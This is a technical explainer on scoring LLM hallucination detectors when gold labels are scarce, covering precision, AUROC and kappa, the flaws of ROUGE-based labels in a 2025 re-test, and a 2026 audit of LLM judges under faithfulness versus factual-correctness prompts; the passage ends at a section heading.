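# Evaluating hallucination detectors without ground-truth labels

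## What it takes to score a hallucination detector

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the documents they were given. A hallucination detector is a program that takes a model's answer and returns either a yes/no flag or a score that should rise with the risk of a hallucination. Measuring how often a detector is right normally requires a set of answers that someone has already marked as sound or hallucinated.

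A test of a hallucination detector has three parts. The generator is the language model whose answers need checking. The detector scores those answers. The label source provides the verdicts that the evaluator uses to score the detector. It may be a panel of people, a rule that counts shared words, or another language model with a grading prompt (an LLM judge). A gold label is a verdict good enough to treat as the truth, and it usually comes from careful human checking.

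Even published benchmarks often lack gold labels in this strict sense. *OpenHalDet* (2026) runs detectors on the same generated responses and requires each detector to give every response one risk score. It labels the responses by comparing them with the dataset's reference answers and, where the dataset has them, known wrong answers. *OpenHalDet* says to treat the results as "scalable reference-grounded labels rather than human-certified factuality judgments".

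### Three meanings of "without ground truth"

"Without ground-truth labels" can mean that the detector gets no reference answer, even though its evaluator may have one. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes a "blind judge", a language model that receives only the question and the answer, looks for signs such as suspiciously specific details or internal contradictions, and returns a probability of hallucination. Many detectors work under the same restriction. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the label rules of several well-known detection papers and points out that the detectors never use the reference answers, which serve only to produce the labels.

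It can also mean that the evaluator has no gold labels showing which test answers are hallucinations. Or it can mean the black-box setting, where only the generator's input and output text are visible, not its probabilities or internal states.

Evaluators who lack gold labels often lack other resources too. For example, a firm that rents a language model to answer staff questions about its own contracts will probably have no stored answers, no labelled errors and no access to the model's internals.

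### The basic measures

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and careful checkers find 50 hallucinations among the answers. A detector flags 80 answers, as follows.

| | Hallucination | Sound answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 915 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all answers that are hallucinations, here 5%. That is realistic for a good recent model. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.8% of responses from the thinking version of GPT-5, released in 2025, contained at least one major incorrect claim.

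Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real hallucinations that the detector flags (45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of sound answers that it does not flag (915 of 950, or 96.3%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (45 of 80, or 56%). Accuracy is 96%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 95%.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence. With its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the same detector has a precision of 94% on a benchmark where 40% of the answers are hallucinations. At a prevalence of 1.7%, its precision is about 30%, so most flags are false alarms.

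Another common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is for detectors that return a score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen sound answer, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a yes/no flag, AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.93 in the table.

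Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, corrected for chance. If *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). The detector and the checkers agree on 960 of the 1,000 answers, so *p* is 0.96. Two labellers who flagged 8% and 5% of the answers at random would agree 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.878 of the time. Kappa is 0.082 / 0.122, or about 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement.

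### Two worlds behind the same flags

Now take the checkers away. Only the right-hand column of the table is left: 80 answers with a flag and 920 without.

Those totals fit the case in the table, where the detector catches 45 of the 50 hallucinations. They fit equally well a case where it catches only 5 and raises 75 false alarms. In that second case, sensitivity is 10%, precision 6%, AUROC 0.51 and kappa 0.02. The detector is barely better than flagging 80 answers at random, which would catch four hallucinations on average. The evaluator sees 80 flags in both cases, possibly on the same answers. Running the detector on another million unlabelled answers would estimate the flag rate more precisely but would not show which case is true.

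Knowing only how many items a classifier put under each label leaves many possible evaluations of it. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) counts them for a test with ten items and two labels. An evaluation here is a combination of how many items truly belong to each label and how many of each the classifier got right, and there are 286 of them. Once the classifier has put four items under one label and six under the other, 35 remain, because between zero and four of the first group can be correct and between zero and six of the second (5 × 7 = 35). The same count for a detector that flags 80 of 1,000 answers leaves 81 × 921 = 74,601 evaluations, including one in which the detector is perfect and one in which it is wrong about every answer. Even if an evaluator knew that exactly 50 answers were hallucinations, the detector could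 have caught any number of them from none to all 50.

### Why a better label source does not settle it

Another program could label the answers, but to grade the detector in the table, which is right 96% of the time, it would have to be right more often than that. If it were, and cost about the same to run, it would make sense to use it instead of the detector, and then it would need grading too. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) calls this regress "infinite monitoring chains". Comparing judges with each other does not end the regress. A disagreement shows that at least one judge is imperfect, but judges may also agree because they share a mistake.

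A label source that is weaker than the detectors it scores can do worse than add noise, because it can reverse their ranking. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that this can happen in yes/no classification when every classifier under test is right wherever the label source is right, and on some further items too. If the label source is right on 900 of 1,000 answers, detector A on those 900 and 20 more, and detector B on those 900 and 60 more, then B is the better detector, by 96% to 92%. Scored against the label source, however, A agrees on 980 answers and B on only 940, because B is marked wrong each time it avoids one of the label source's mistakes. In a real test, Dorner and colleagues used labels from the model Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to rank ten leading models of mid-2024 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The order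 was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

A label source that resembles the detector inflates the detector's score. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM judge with three worked examples in its prompt against labels from a plain LLM judge. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.929 against those labels but 0.692 against human labels.

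*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general theorem about moving a classifier from labelled data to unlabelled data of a different kind. With no assumptions about the classifier or how the data changed, one can identify its accuracy on the new data only if one can also identify the probability of each label for each input. Anyone who had those probabilities for hallucinations would already have the best possible detector.

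The error rate can be computed without new labels if we assume something about how the new data relate to the old labelled data. We could assume that an answer with a given wording is as likely to be false now as it was then, or that hallucinations look the same as before and only their share has changed. Garg and colleagues give an example in which these two assumptions produce different error rates from the same data, and nothing in the unlabelled data shows which is right.

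In practice, evaluators can sometimes avoid this circularity. A label source may have information that the detector lacks, such as the reference answers in question-answering benchmarks. People can also grade a sample of answers, even if they are far too slow to check every one. The firm has no reference answers for its contracts, so it has to rely on people grading a sample.

### Why people supply so few labels

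Labeling takes money and time, and Corrada-Emmanuel treats the lack of both as an everyday condition of industrial use. Labeling costs much more when errors are rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark on hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, two experts compared 1,161 real reviews from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024 with the papers under review. They found 20 hallucinations, a prevalence of 1.7%. Even 20 hallucinations are too few to measure a detector's sensitivity precisely. If a detector caught 16 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 58% to 92%.

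Chen and colleagues, a team at Amazon, drew up a list of what a benchmark for detectors should ideally have:

1. hallucinations that arose in ordinary generation, with nobody inserting them or prompting for them;
2. test labels that people have verified;
3. tasks that are in demand but hard to check, above all those with long source documents;
4. training labels with realistic mistakes in them, since many teams train detectors on imperfect labels;
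5. both contradictions of the source and claims that the source cannot verify;
6. answers from several language models;
7. several subject areas.

The TRIVIA+ paper reviews 23 earlier benchmarks and finds none with all seven properties. It reports that TRIVIA+ has all seven, which is less surprising because the same people wrote the list and built the benchmark. The paper doesn't present the list as exhaustive, but the list is useful for showing why such a benchmark is expensive to build, since human-verified labels are harder to get for long documents.

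The source documents in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. The team trained 18 annotators in two rounds, after which an individual annotator was right about 77% of the time. That is well below the accuracy of the detector in the table, so one such annotator could not have graded that detector. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time, and the team collected up to six votes per sample. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was still only 0.46. To avoid spending this effort on sound answers, the team had selected questions where one generator's answer shared almost no words with the reference answer. That helped raise the prevalence to 35%, so precision on TRIVIA+ is a poor guide to precision in a product where 5% of answers are bad.

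Raters disagree on older benchmarks too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge news summaries from two collections that already had human labels. Two of the team then re-judged 41 summaries from one collection and 100 from the other, all cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. They agreed with each other on 88% and 83% of these, respectively. Where both models contradicted the original label, the final verdict matched the models' judgment in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other. The models' written reasons may have swayed some of these verdicts, since the adjudicators could see them. Short factual answers seem easier to judge. Two annotators working independently for Valjakka and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 on 300 question-answer pairs.

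Correct text is abundant, but a result in learning theory suggests that it is not enough on its own. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) models a detector that receives an endless stream of true statements and may query whether the generator can produce a given statement. The detector must eventually settle whether the generator ever produces a false one. For most collections of possible "worlds", no detector can do this, roughly because true examples never rule out a larger world in which more statements are true. If the stream also includes false statements, labelled as such, the task becomes possible for every countable collection. The model is very idealised, with no prompts and no time limit, and it concerns building detectors more than grading them, but it does give a reason to pay for labelled errors.

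### Faithful or correct

Raters can also disagree because "hallucination" has two meanings. An answer is faithful if a given source or reference supports everything in it. It is factually correct if it is true of the world, whatever the source says. Answers often meet both standards or neither. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. The summary is both unfaithful to the article and factually wrong.

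An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the source describes the Battle of Gettysburg as having the most casualties of the American Civil War but gives no number. The answer adds that there were "over 50,000 casualties". That figure is in line with commonly cited estimates, so a judge of factual correctness would probably accept it. Under the TRIVIA+ rules, however, the sentence counts as "Not Mentioned", and one such sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful. Under the same rules, annotators must also accept a claim that is plainly wrong if the source supports it.

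The right standard depends on the task. Someone who wants a contract summarised needs faithfulness, and someone who asks a chatbot a general-knowledge question needs correctness. A detector built for one standard will look poor against labels made for the other, and a label source can apply the wrong standard without anybody noticing.

In place of gold labels, researchers have used automatic labels from word overlap or LLM judges, planted known errors, and tested whether a detector's verdict changes as it should when the input changes. Others have inferred accuracy from the pattern of agreement between several detectors, or combined a small human audit with many automatic verdicts.

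## Labels from word overlap: the 2025 re-test of published detectors

Counting words is the automatic labeling method that takes the least computation. An evaluator can mark a generated answer as a hallucination when it shares too few words with the dataset's reference answer. The usual measure is ROUGE-L, one of a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for grading automatic summaries.

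ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the generated answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that subsequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. Most evaluators use F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the subsequence's length divided by the total number of words in both texts. They then choose a cutoff and call every answer below it a hallucination. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists four papers that used a cutoff of 0.5 and two that tried a range from 0.1 to 1.

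### A correct answer that fails

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reply has 12 words, the reference has one, and they share one word, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (12 + 1), or 0.15. A reply of just "1813" would have scored 1, but with a cutoff of 0.3, the longer correct answer counts as a hallucination.

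The common subsequence cannot be longer than the reference, so an answer of *n* words scores at most 2*r* / (*n* + *r*) against a shorter reference of *r* words. At a cutoff of 0.3, any answer more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference is labeled a hallucination, whatever it contains. For example, if the reference is just "1813", the answer "It came out in 1813" passes with 0.33, but "The novel came out in 1813" fails with 0.29.

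The rule can also label a wrong answer as correct. If a model is asked how many episodes a television season had and answers "23 episodes" when the reference answer is "24 episodes", half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the answer passes.

Word overlap worked better for the systems that researchers first graded with it. Santilli and colleagues point out that those systems had trained on the dataset and learned to answer in its style. A chatbot that was not trained on the dataset tends to answer in full sentences.

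### The re-test

Janiak and colleagues tested how much this matters for published detectors. They prompted two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions "as briefly as possible" from three sets: NQ-Open (3,610 questions that people had typed into Google), TriviaQA (3,842) and SQuAD (4,150). They ran six detectors on the answers and scored each detector twice, changing only the source of the labels. One set of labels came from ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.3. The other came from an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer.

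Three of the detectors are enough to show the pattern:

- Perplexity measures how improbable the words of the answer were, on average, according to the generator's own probabilities.
- Semantic Entropy takes ten more answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and rises as the answers scatter over more groups.
- Eigenscore also takes ten answers but compares their representations inside the generator, and rises as these spread out.

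The other three methods (length-normalised entropy, LogDet and eRank) also need the generator's probabilities or internal states. The team adapted eRank for hallucination detection itself, while the other five of the six methods already existed. It also included answer length as a baseline, treating longer answers as more suspect. The AUROC values were as follows.

| Generator | Detector | NQ-Open, overlap labels | NQ-Open, judge labels | Mean of three sets, overlap labels | Mean of three sets, judge labels |
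|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Llama | Semantic Entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Llama | Eigenscore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Llama | Answer length | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Mistral | Semantic Entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Mistral | Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
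| Mistral | Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With overlap labels, answer length had a higher average than all six detectors for both generators. Semantic Entropy ranked first for both with judge labels, ahead of length by 0.12 on Llama's answers and 0.07 on Mistral's.

On Llama's answers, Perplexity and Semantic Entropy did about as well with either set of labels, except on TriviaQA, where they did better with the judge's. The large drops with the judge's labels were mostly on Mistral's answers, where the two sets of labels also disagreed most. The overlap rule marked 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers correct and the judge marked 39.0% correct, so at least four in five of the answers the judge accepted failed the overlap rule.

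### Checking the figures

The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* reports performance drops of up to 45.9%. That figure is for Perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues divided the difference, 0.268, by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score, as is normal for a drop, gives 31.5%. The paper is inconsistent about which score it divides by, giving eRank's average loss on Llama's answers as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another. Neither method suits AUROC very well, because guessing already scores 0.5. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing (0.268 of 0.352).

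Perplexity's 0.852 may well also come from reading the detector backwards, so that the answers the generator was most confident about count as the most suspect. A useless detector should land below 0.5 about as often as above it, but none of the 216 AUROC values in the paper's full results is below 0.5, even though a dozen are within 0.02 of it. The most likely explanation is that the team read each detector in whichever direction worked better on the labels at hand. On Mistral's answers, Perplexity goes down as answers get longer (the correlation is −0.42), while the overlap rule tends to mark long answers as wrong, so reversing Perplexity would improve its score. Someone without labels would have no reason to reverse it. Eigenscore is a clearer example of the effect of length, since it goes up with length on both generators.

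The evidence for trusting the judge over the overlap rule comes from a human check of 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Three people graded each answer and agreed well (kappa 0.80). Against their verdicts, the judge and the overlap rule both had a sensitivity of 0.957, but the judge had higher precision, at 0.736 compared with 0.401 for the overlap rule.

The paper reports only these rates, but just one set of whole numbers fits them. People labeled 70 of the 200 answers as hallucinations, and the judge and the overlap rule each flagged 67 of those 70. Of the 130 sound answers, the judge flagged 24 and the overlap rule flagged 100. Cohen's kappas calculated from these counts match the paper's agreement figures, 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for the overlap rule.

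Janiak and colleagues chose the 200 answers to include many on which the two label sources disagreed, so the answers are not a random sample. In their appendix, they describe all 200 as disagreements, which can't be right. If the sources had disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would have flagged each answer, and their sensitivities would add up to 1, but they add up to 1.91. Judging by the counts, the sources disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the 200.

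Whenever the overlap rule and the judge disagree, one of them is wrong, so both probably look worse in this sample than they would on ordinary answers. The overlap rule had an average precision of 0.629 over all of Mistral's answers, with the judge's verdicts as the standard. The human check is good evidence that the judge is the better source of labels, but 0.401 is not an estimate of how often the overlap rule is right when it flags an answer.

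The text around these numbers is also unreliable. In the August 2025 preprint, the team wrote that ROUGE had high precision but missed many hallucinations, which is the reverse of what the table shows. They corrected that sentence in the version published that November, but the next paragraph still refers to ROUGE's "high precision". The table is unchanged and fits the *Pride and Prejudice* example, since the overlap rule catches nearly all the hallucinations but also flags many correct answers.

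### What random label errors do

Random labeling errors should make every detector look worse, so bad labels alone do not explain why a detector would look better than it is.

Let *a* be the share of apparent hallucinations that are really sound, and *b* the share of apparently sound answers that are really hallucinations. Let *A* be the detector's true AUROC. Now draw one answer that the label source calls a hallucination and one that it calls sound. The observed AUROC is the chance that the detector gives the first a higher score. There are four cases:

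- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The first answer scores higher with probability *A*.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability *ab*. The first answer scores higher with probability 1 − *A*.
- Both answers are really sound, with probability *a*(1 − *b*). The detector has nothing to separate, and the chance is one half.
- Both answers are really hallucinations, with probability (1 − *a*)*b*. The chance is again one half.

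Adding these up gives

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5).

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.71. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) give an equivalent formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, a general study of learning from incorrect labels. Santilli and colleagues work through the same four cases for hallucination detectors.

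The derivation assumes that among answers with the same true label, the label source's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score. If that holds, the factor 1 − *a* − *b* is the same for every detector. The detectors' evaluation scores all shrink towards 0.5 and keep their order as long as *a* + *b* is below 1, though a small sample can reorder detectors whose evaluation scores are close. Dorner and colleagues proved that rankings can reverse, but this does not contradict the derivation because in their setting the classifiers' mistakes all fall on items that the label source also gets wrong.

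The shrinkage can still be severe when hallucinations are rare. For example, a label source might catch 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 10% of sound answers. If half the answers are hallucinations, *a* and *b* are both 0.1, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to score 0.74. If only 5% are hallucinations, about two thirds of the flagged answers are actually sound, and the same detector appears to score about 0.59.

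We can test the formula on Eigenscore, which scored 0.669 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers with judge labels. The overlap rule labeled 92.2% of these answers hallucinations, while the judge labeled only 61.0%. If the judge is always right, at least a third of the answers the rule flagged were not hallucinations. By the formula, random errors at that rate would have lowered Eigenscore's score to 0.61 or less, but it rose to 0.873 with overlap labels.

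The judge's own mistakes may have lowered the AUROC it gives Eigenscore. If they are random and as common as in the human check, Eigenscore's true AUROC would be about 0.74, still well below the 0.873 measured with overlap labels. Random errors in the overlap labels could only have lowered the measured AUROC. The overlap rule's errors must therefore be correlated with Eigenscore, with the correct answers it wrongly flags tending to get high Eigenscore values.

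### Length as the link

Answer length probably inflates Eigenscore's results under the word-overlap rule. The rule tends to mark long answers wrong, and Eigenscore rises with length (the correlation is 0.89 on Mistral's answers and 0.83 on Llama's). A long, correct answer can therefore be labeled wrong and get a high Eigenscore, which the evaluator counts as a successful detection.

Two further experiments by Janiak and colleagues fit this explanation. In one, they put five sample questions with very short answers in the prompt, which led the generators to answer in the dataset's style. The gap between Mistral's two Eigenscore results on NQ-Open halved, from 0.204 (0.873 and 0.669) to 0.103 (0.789 and 0.686). In the other, they repeated the sentences of Mistral's answers, adding words but no information. On NQ-Open, AUROC with overlap labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.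 The paper doesn't name the detector used in that experiment. The starting values match Perplexity's main results on NQ-Open and TriviaQA but not on SQuAD, where the experiment starts at 0.842 and Perplexity's main result is 0.516.

Better evidence comes from Santilli and colleagues, who published a similar study a few months earlier. They tested eight detection methods on answers from four models to four question sets, using seven sources of labels. Measures of answer length were competitive with the real detectors when the labels came from word overlap or from embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning), but ranked last when the labels came from LLM judges. The team also collected four human judgments on each of 450 answers, and the LLM judges agreed with these more than the other label sources did.

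The next best method was a variant of ROUGE-L that needs no LLM. It uses only ROUGE-L recall and requires a score of 1, so an answer passes if it contains every word of the reference in the right order. Extra words don't lower the score, so the long *Pride and Prejudice* answer passes. A model could exploit this by listing several candidate answers, and Santilli and colleagues recommend using an LLM judge where possible.

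Even with the effect of length removed, the remaining label errors might not be random. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could also link label errors to a generator's uncertainty, since they can raise that uncertainty and make a match with the reference less likely. Chen and colleagues made three sets of imperfect labels for TRIVIA+ in which the chance of an error depends on the sample, which is closer to how real label sources fail.

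Answer length is somewhat informative about hallucinations. With judge labels and no sample answers in the prompt, its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.69 in all six combinations of generator and question set. *The Illusion of Progress* makes the stronger claim that simple length measures can match Semantic Entropy. With sample answers in the prompt, they came close. The best length measure averaged 0.751 on Llama's answers and 0.713 on Mistral's, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for Semantic Entropy. Both methods scored slightly higher than Eigenscore.

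Whether length causes hallucinations is less clear. When Janiak and colleagues told a model to answer briefly, normally or in detail, its accuracy was 70%, 63% and 60% respectively. They conclude in the main text that length is a contributing cause, but contradict this in an appendix, where they deny that it is a direct one. A longer answer contains more statements that can be wrong, which would be enough to explain the result. The experiment also shows that length can stop working as a detector when the prompt changes. When the model answered briefly, its wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as its right ones. When it answered in detail, both averaged 197.

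Answer length takes almost no compute and needs only the text, so any comparison of detectors should include it. If a detector doesn't outperform length on the same labels, its AUROC is no evidence that it measures anything more than length.

### Other automatic metrics

Janiak and colleagues tested how well ROUGE and four other metrics predicted the judge's verdicts when the generators had no sample answers to copy. The others were BLEU, which also counts shared words, and the newer BERTScore, SummaC and UniEval, which use trained language models. ROUGE did best on both generators, with AUROCs of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. ROUGE scores rank answers fairly well, so the labeling errors come partly from the fixed cutoff of 0.3, which marks most of Mistral's correct answers as wrong. Santilli and colleagues likewise found that the best cutoff varies between question sets and depends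 heavily on how wordy the answers are.

The largest study of such metrics is *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It covers 37 language models from five families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and five ways of choosing each next word. The metrics range from word overlap to GPT-4 as a judge. The 37 models answered questions from TruthfulQA and held conversations based on FaithDial, a dataset of dialogues with source texts. But the team compared the metrics with human labels on two other datasets, Begin and HaluEval, which already contained labelled responses from older systems. The number of models in the study is therefore little indication of how widely anyone has checked the metrics against human judgment.

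Few metrics did well on both labelled datasets. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogues, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on the three parts of Begin. On the two parts of HaluEval, it scored only 0.49 and 0.53, where guessing would give between 0.50 and 0.56. A consistency metric from UniEval averaged 0.50, no better than guessing. Correlations between metrics were mostly weak, so a team that switched metrics could easily reach a different conclusion about the same models.

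Strong agreement between metrics can be misleading, which is the mirage in the subtitle. On two parts of Begin, UniEval's consistency metric and a version of BERTScore were right about the same responses more than 80% of the time. Kulkarni and colleagues found that both metrics labeled every response a hallucination. Because most responses in those parts were hallucinations, both were usually right and largely agreed with the better metrics.

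Refusals also make detectors harder to evaluate. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models, which often declined to answer, scored low on the BERTScore variant and high on Critic and GPT-4. Janiak and colleagues told their judge to label refusals separately but then counted them as hallucinations. Llama declined 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when its prompt included sample answers. Those refusals, nearly a fifth of its answers, count as hallucinations although they make no false claim, so a detector that looks for false claims is penalized for not flagging them.

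GPT-4 had the highest average agreement with the human labels, at 0.74. The comparison is rough because the team scored yes/no metrics with a weighted F1 and the others with the area under the precision-recall curve. Still, all three studies found that an LLM judge matched human verdicts more closely than word overlap or the other automatic metrics they compared it with. Valjakka and colleagues' 2026 audit shows that such judges need checking too.

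## Labels from a language-model judge: the 2026 Helsinki audit

An LLM judge's labels depend heavily on how its prompt defines a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues at the University of Helsinki measured this effect by comparing seven judges' labels with human labels on 900 answers.

The Helsinki audit used 300 questions, drawn in roughly equal shares from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers and found hallucinations in 45% of Llama's, 38% of Gemma's and 51% of Mistral's.

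Four of the judges were commercial models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic. The other three were small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The last two were also among the generators.

### Two definitions of a hallucination

The audit treats an answer as a set of claims and compares each claim *c* with the dataset's reference answers *R*. It defines a hallucination in two ways:

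- Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that *R* does not support.
- Under factual correctness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that *R* contradicts, or any specific, checkable claim that is false.

The first definition requires some claim *c* that the reference answer *R* does not support (*R* ⊭ *c*). The second requires some *c* that *R* contradicts (*R* ⊨ ¬*c*), or some *c* that is verifiable and not true. The first condition is much weaker than contradiction, and short reference answers fail to support almost any claim.

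One question in the audit is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". Four possible answers would receive the following labels under the two definitions.

| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Sound | Sound |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Hallucination | Sound |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | Hallucination | Hallucination |
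| Sydney | Hallucination | Hallucination |

They differ here only on a correct answer that adds a true detail. Chatbots often write such answers, and one of the three generators added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria.

The annotators judged the answers on factual correctness. They checked each claim against the reference answer first and, if that did not settle it, consulted Wikipedia or searched the web. A second annotator agreed with the first on 271 of 300 answers (kappa 0.808).

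Valjakka and colleagues review detection papers and class most of their label rules as faithfulness rules, because those rules only compare an answer with the reference. For example, in the 2024 *Nature* paper on Semantic Entropy, GPT-4 judged whether a sentence-length answer meant the same as the expected one, without separately checking whether it was true.

### Changing the definition in the prompt

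Each judge labelled the answers with both a faithfulness prompt and a factual-correctness prompt. Under the faithfulness prompt, the judge must count any unsupported claim as a hallucination and may not use outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, it must distinguish claims that are missing from the reference from claims that the reference contradicts. Changing the prompt had the largest effect on Mistral's 300 answers, where people had found 153 hallucinations. In the table, a false alarm is a sound answer that the judge flagged, and a miss is a hallucination that it accepted.

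| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | False alarms / misses | Kappa, factual-correctness prompt | False alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 144 / 0 | 0.619 | 40 / 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 117 / 2 | 0.626 | 32 / 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 | 72 / 19 | 0.601 | 23 / 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 28 / 18 | 0.706 | 24 / 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 | 60 / 33 | 0.496 | 15 / 61 |
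| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 | 89 / 28 | 0.428 | 34 / 52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 | 65 / 43 | 0.218 | 2 / 117 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 accepted only three of the 300 answers, so its agreement with people was barely above chance. With the other prompt, its kappa rose to 0.619 on the same answers, from 0.306 to 0.779 on Llama's answers, and from 0.240 to 0.766 on Gemma's. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa barely changed on Mistral's answers and rose by at most about 0.05 on the others.

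The audit does not show that Claude Opus 4.7 is the better judge in general. GPT-5.4 seems to have followed the faithfulness prompt literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted many true additions despite the instructions. GPT-5.4 might therefore have been the better choice for faithfulness labels, but the team collected no human labels for faithfulness that could confirm this.

Methods without an LLM judge did worse than the commercial judges given the factual-correctness prompt. Word overlap, with its cutoff tuned on human labels, reached kappas between 0.35 and 0.47. The team also tried a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, which is a strict test of faithfulness. At its standard cutoff, the model flagged nearly every answer, and its kappa never exceeded 0.053.

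### Testing the explanation

The factual-correctness prompt was also longer than the faithfulness prompt, with three numbered rules and a five-question decision tree, so the extra guidance could have caused the improvement. To find out, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured prompt for each definition and had GPT-5-mini label all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

With the faithfulness definition, kappa was 0.409 for the short prompt and 0.305 for the structured one. With the factual-correctness definition, it was 0.714 and 0.739. Switching from faithfulness to factual correctness thus raised kappa by at least 0.3 for both prompts. Adding structure lowered kappa under faithfulness and made little difference under factual correctness. The short factual-correctness prompt states the key rule in one sentence: "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination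 if it is true."

A second experiment tested whether extra details cause the false alarms. The team took the 140 answers that both annotators had called sound and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shorten each one to its core. The model could delete words but not add or change any. People then checked every shortened version without seeing the judge's labels and rejected two, which left 138 pairs. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

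GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). It changed its verdict from hallucination to sound on 45 answers and from sound to hallucination on four. People had found nothing wrong with the original answers, so the judge's flags were false alarms. Extra details explain more than half of the false alarms on the original answers, but not all of them.

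The factual-correctness prompt is harder for the judge. The reference answer "Melbourne" doesn't show whether Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, so the judge must rely on what it learned in training. For such details, it no longer has an advantage over a detector that works without a reference answer, and it may have the same gaps in knowledge.

### Where the judges still fail

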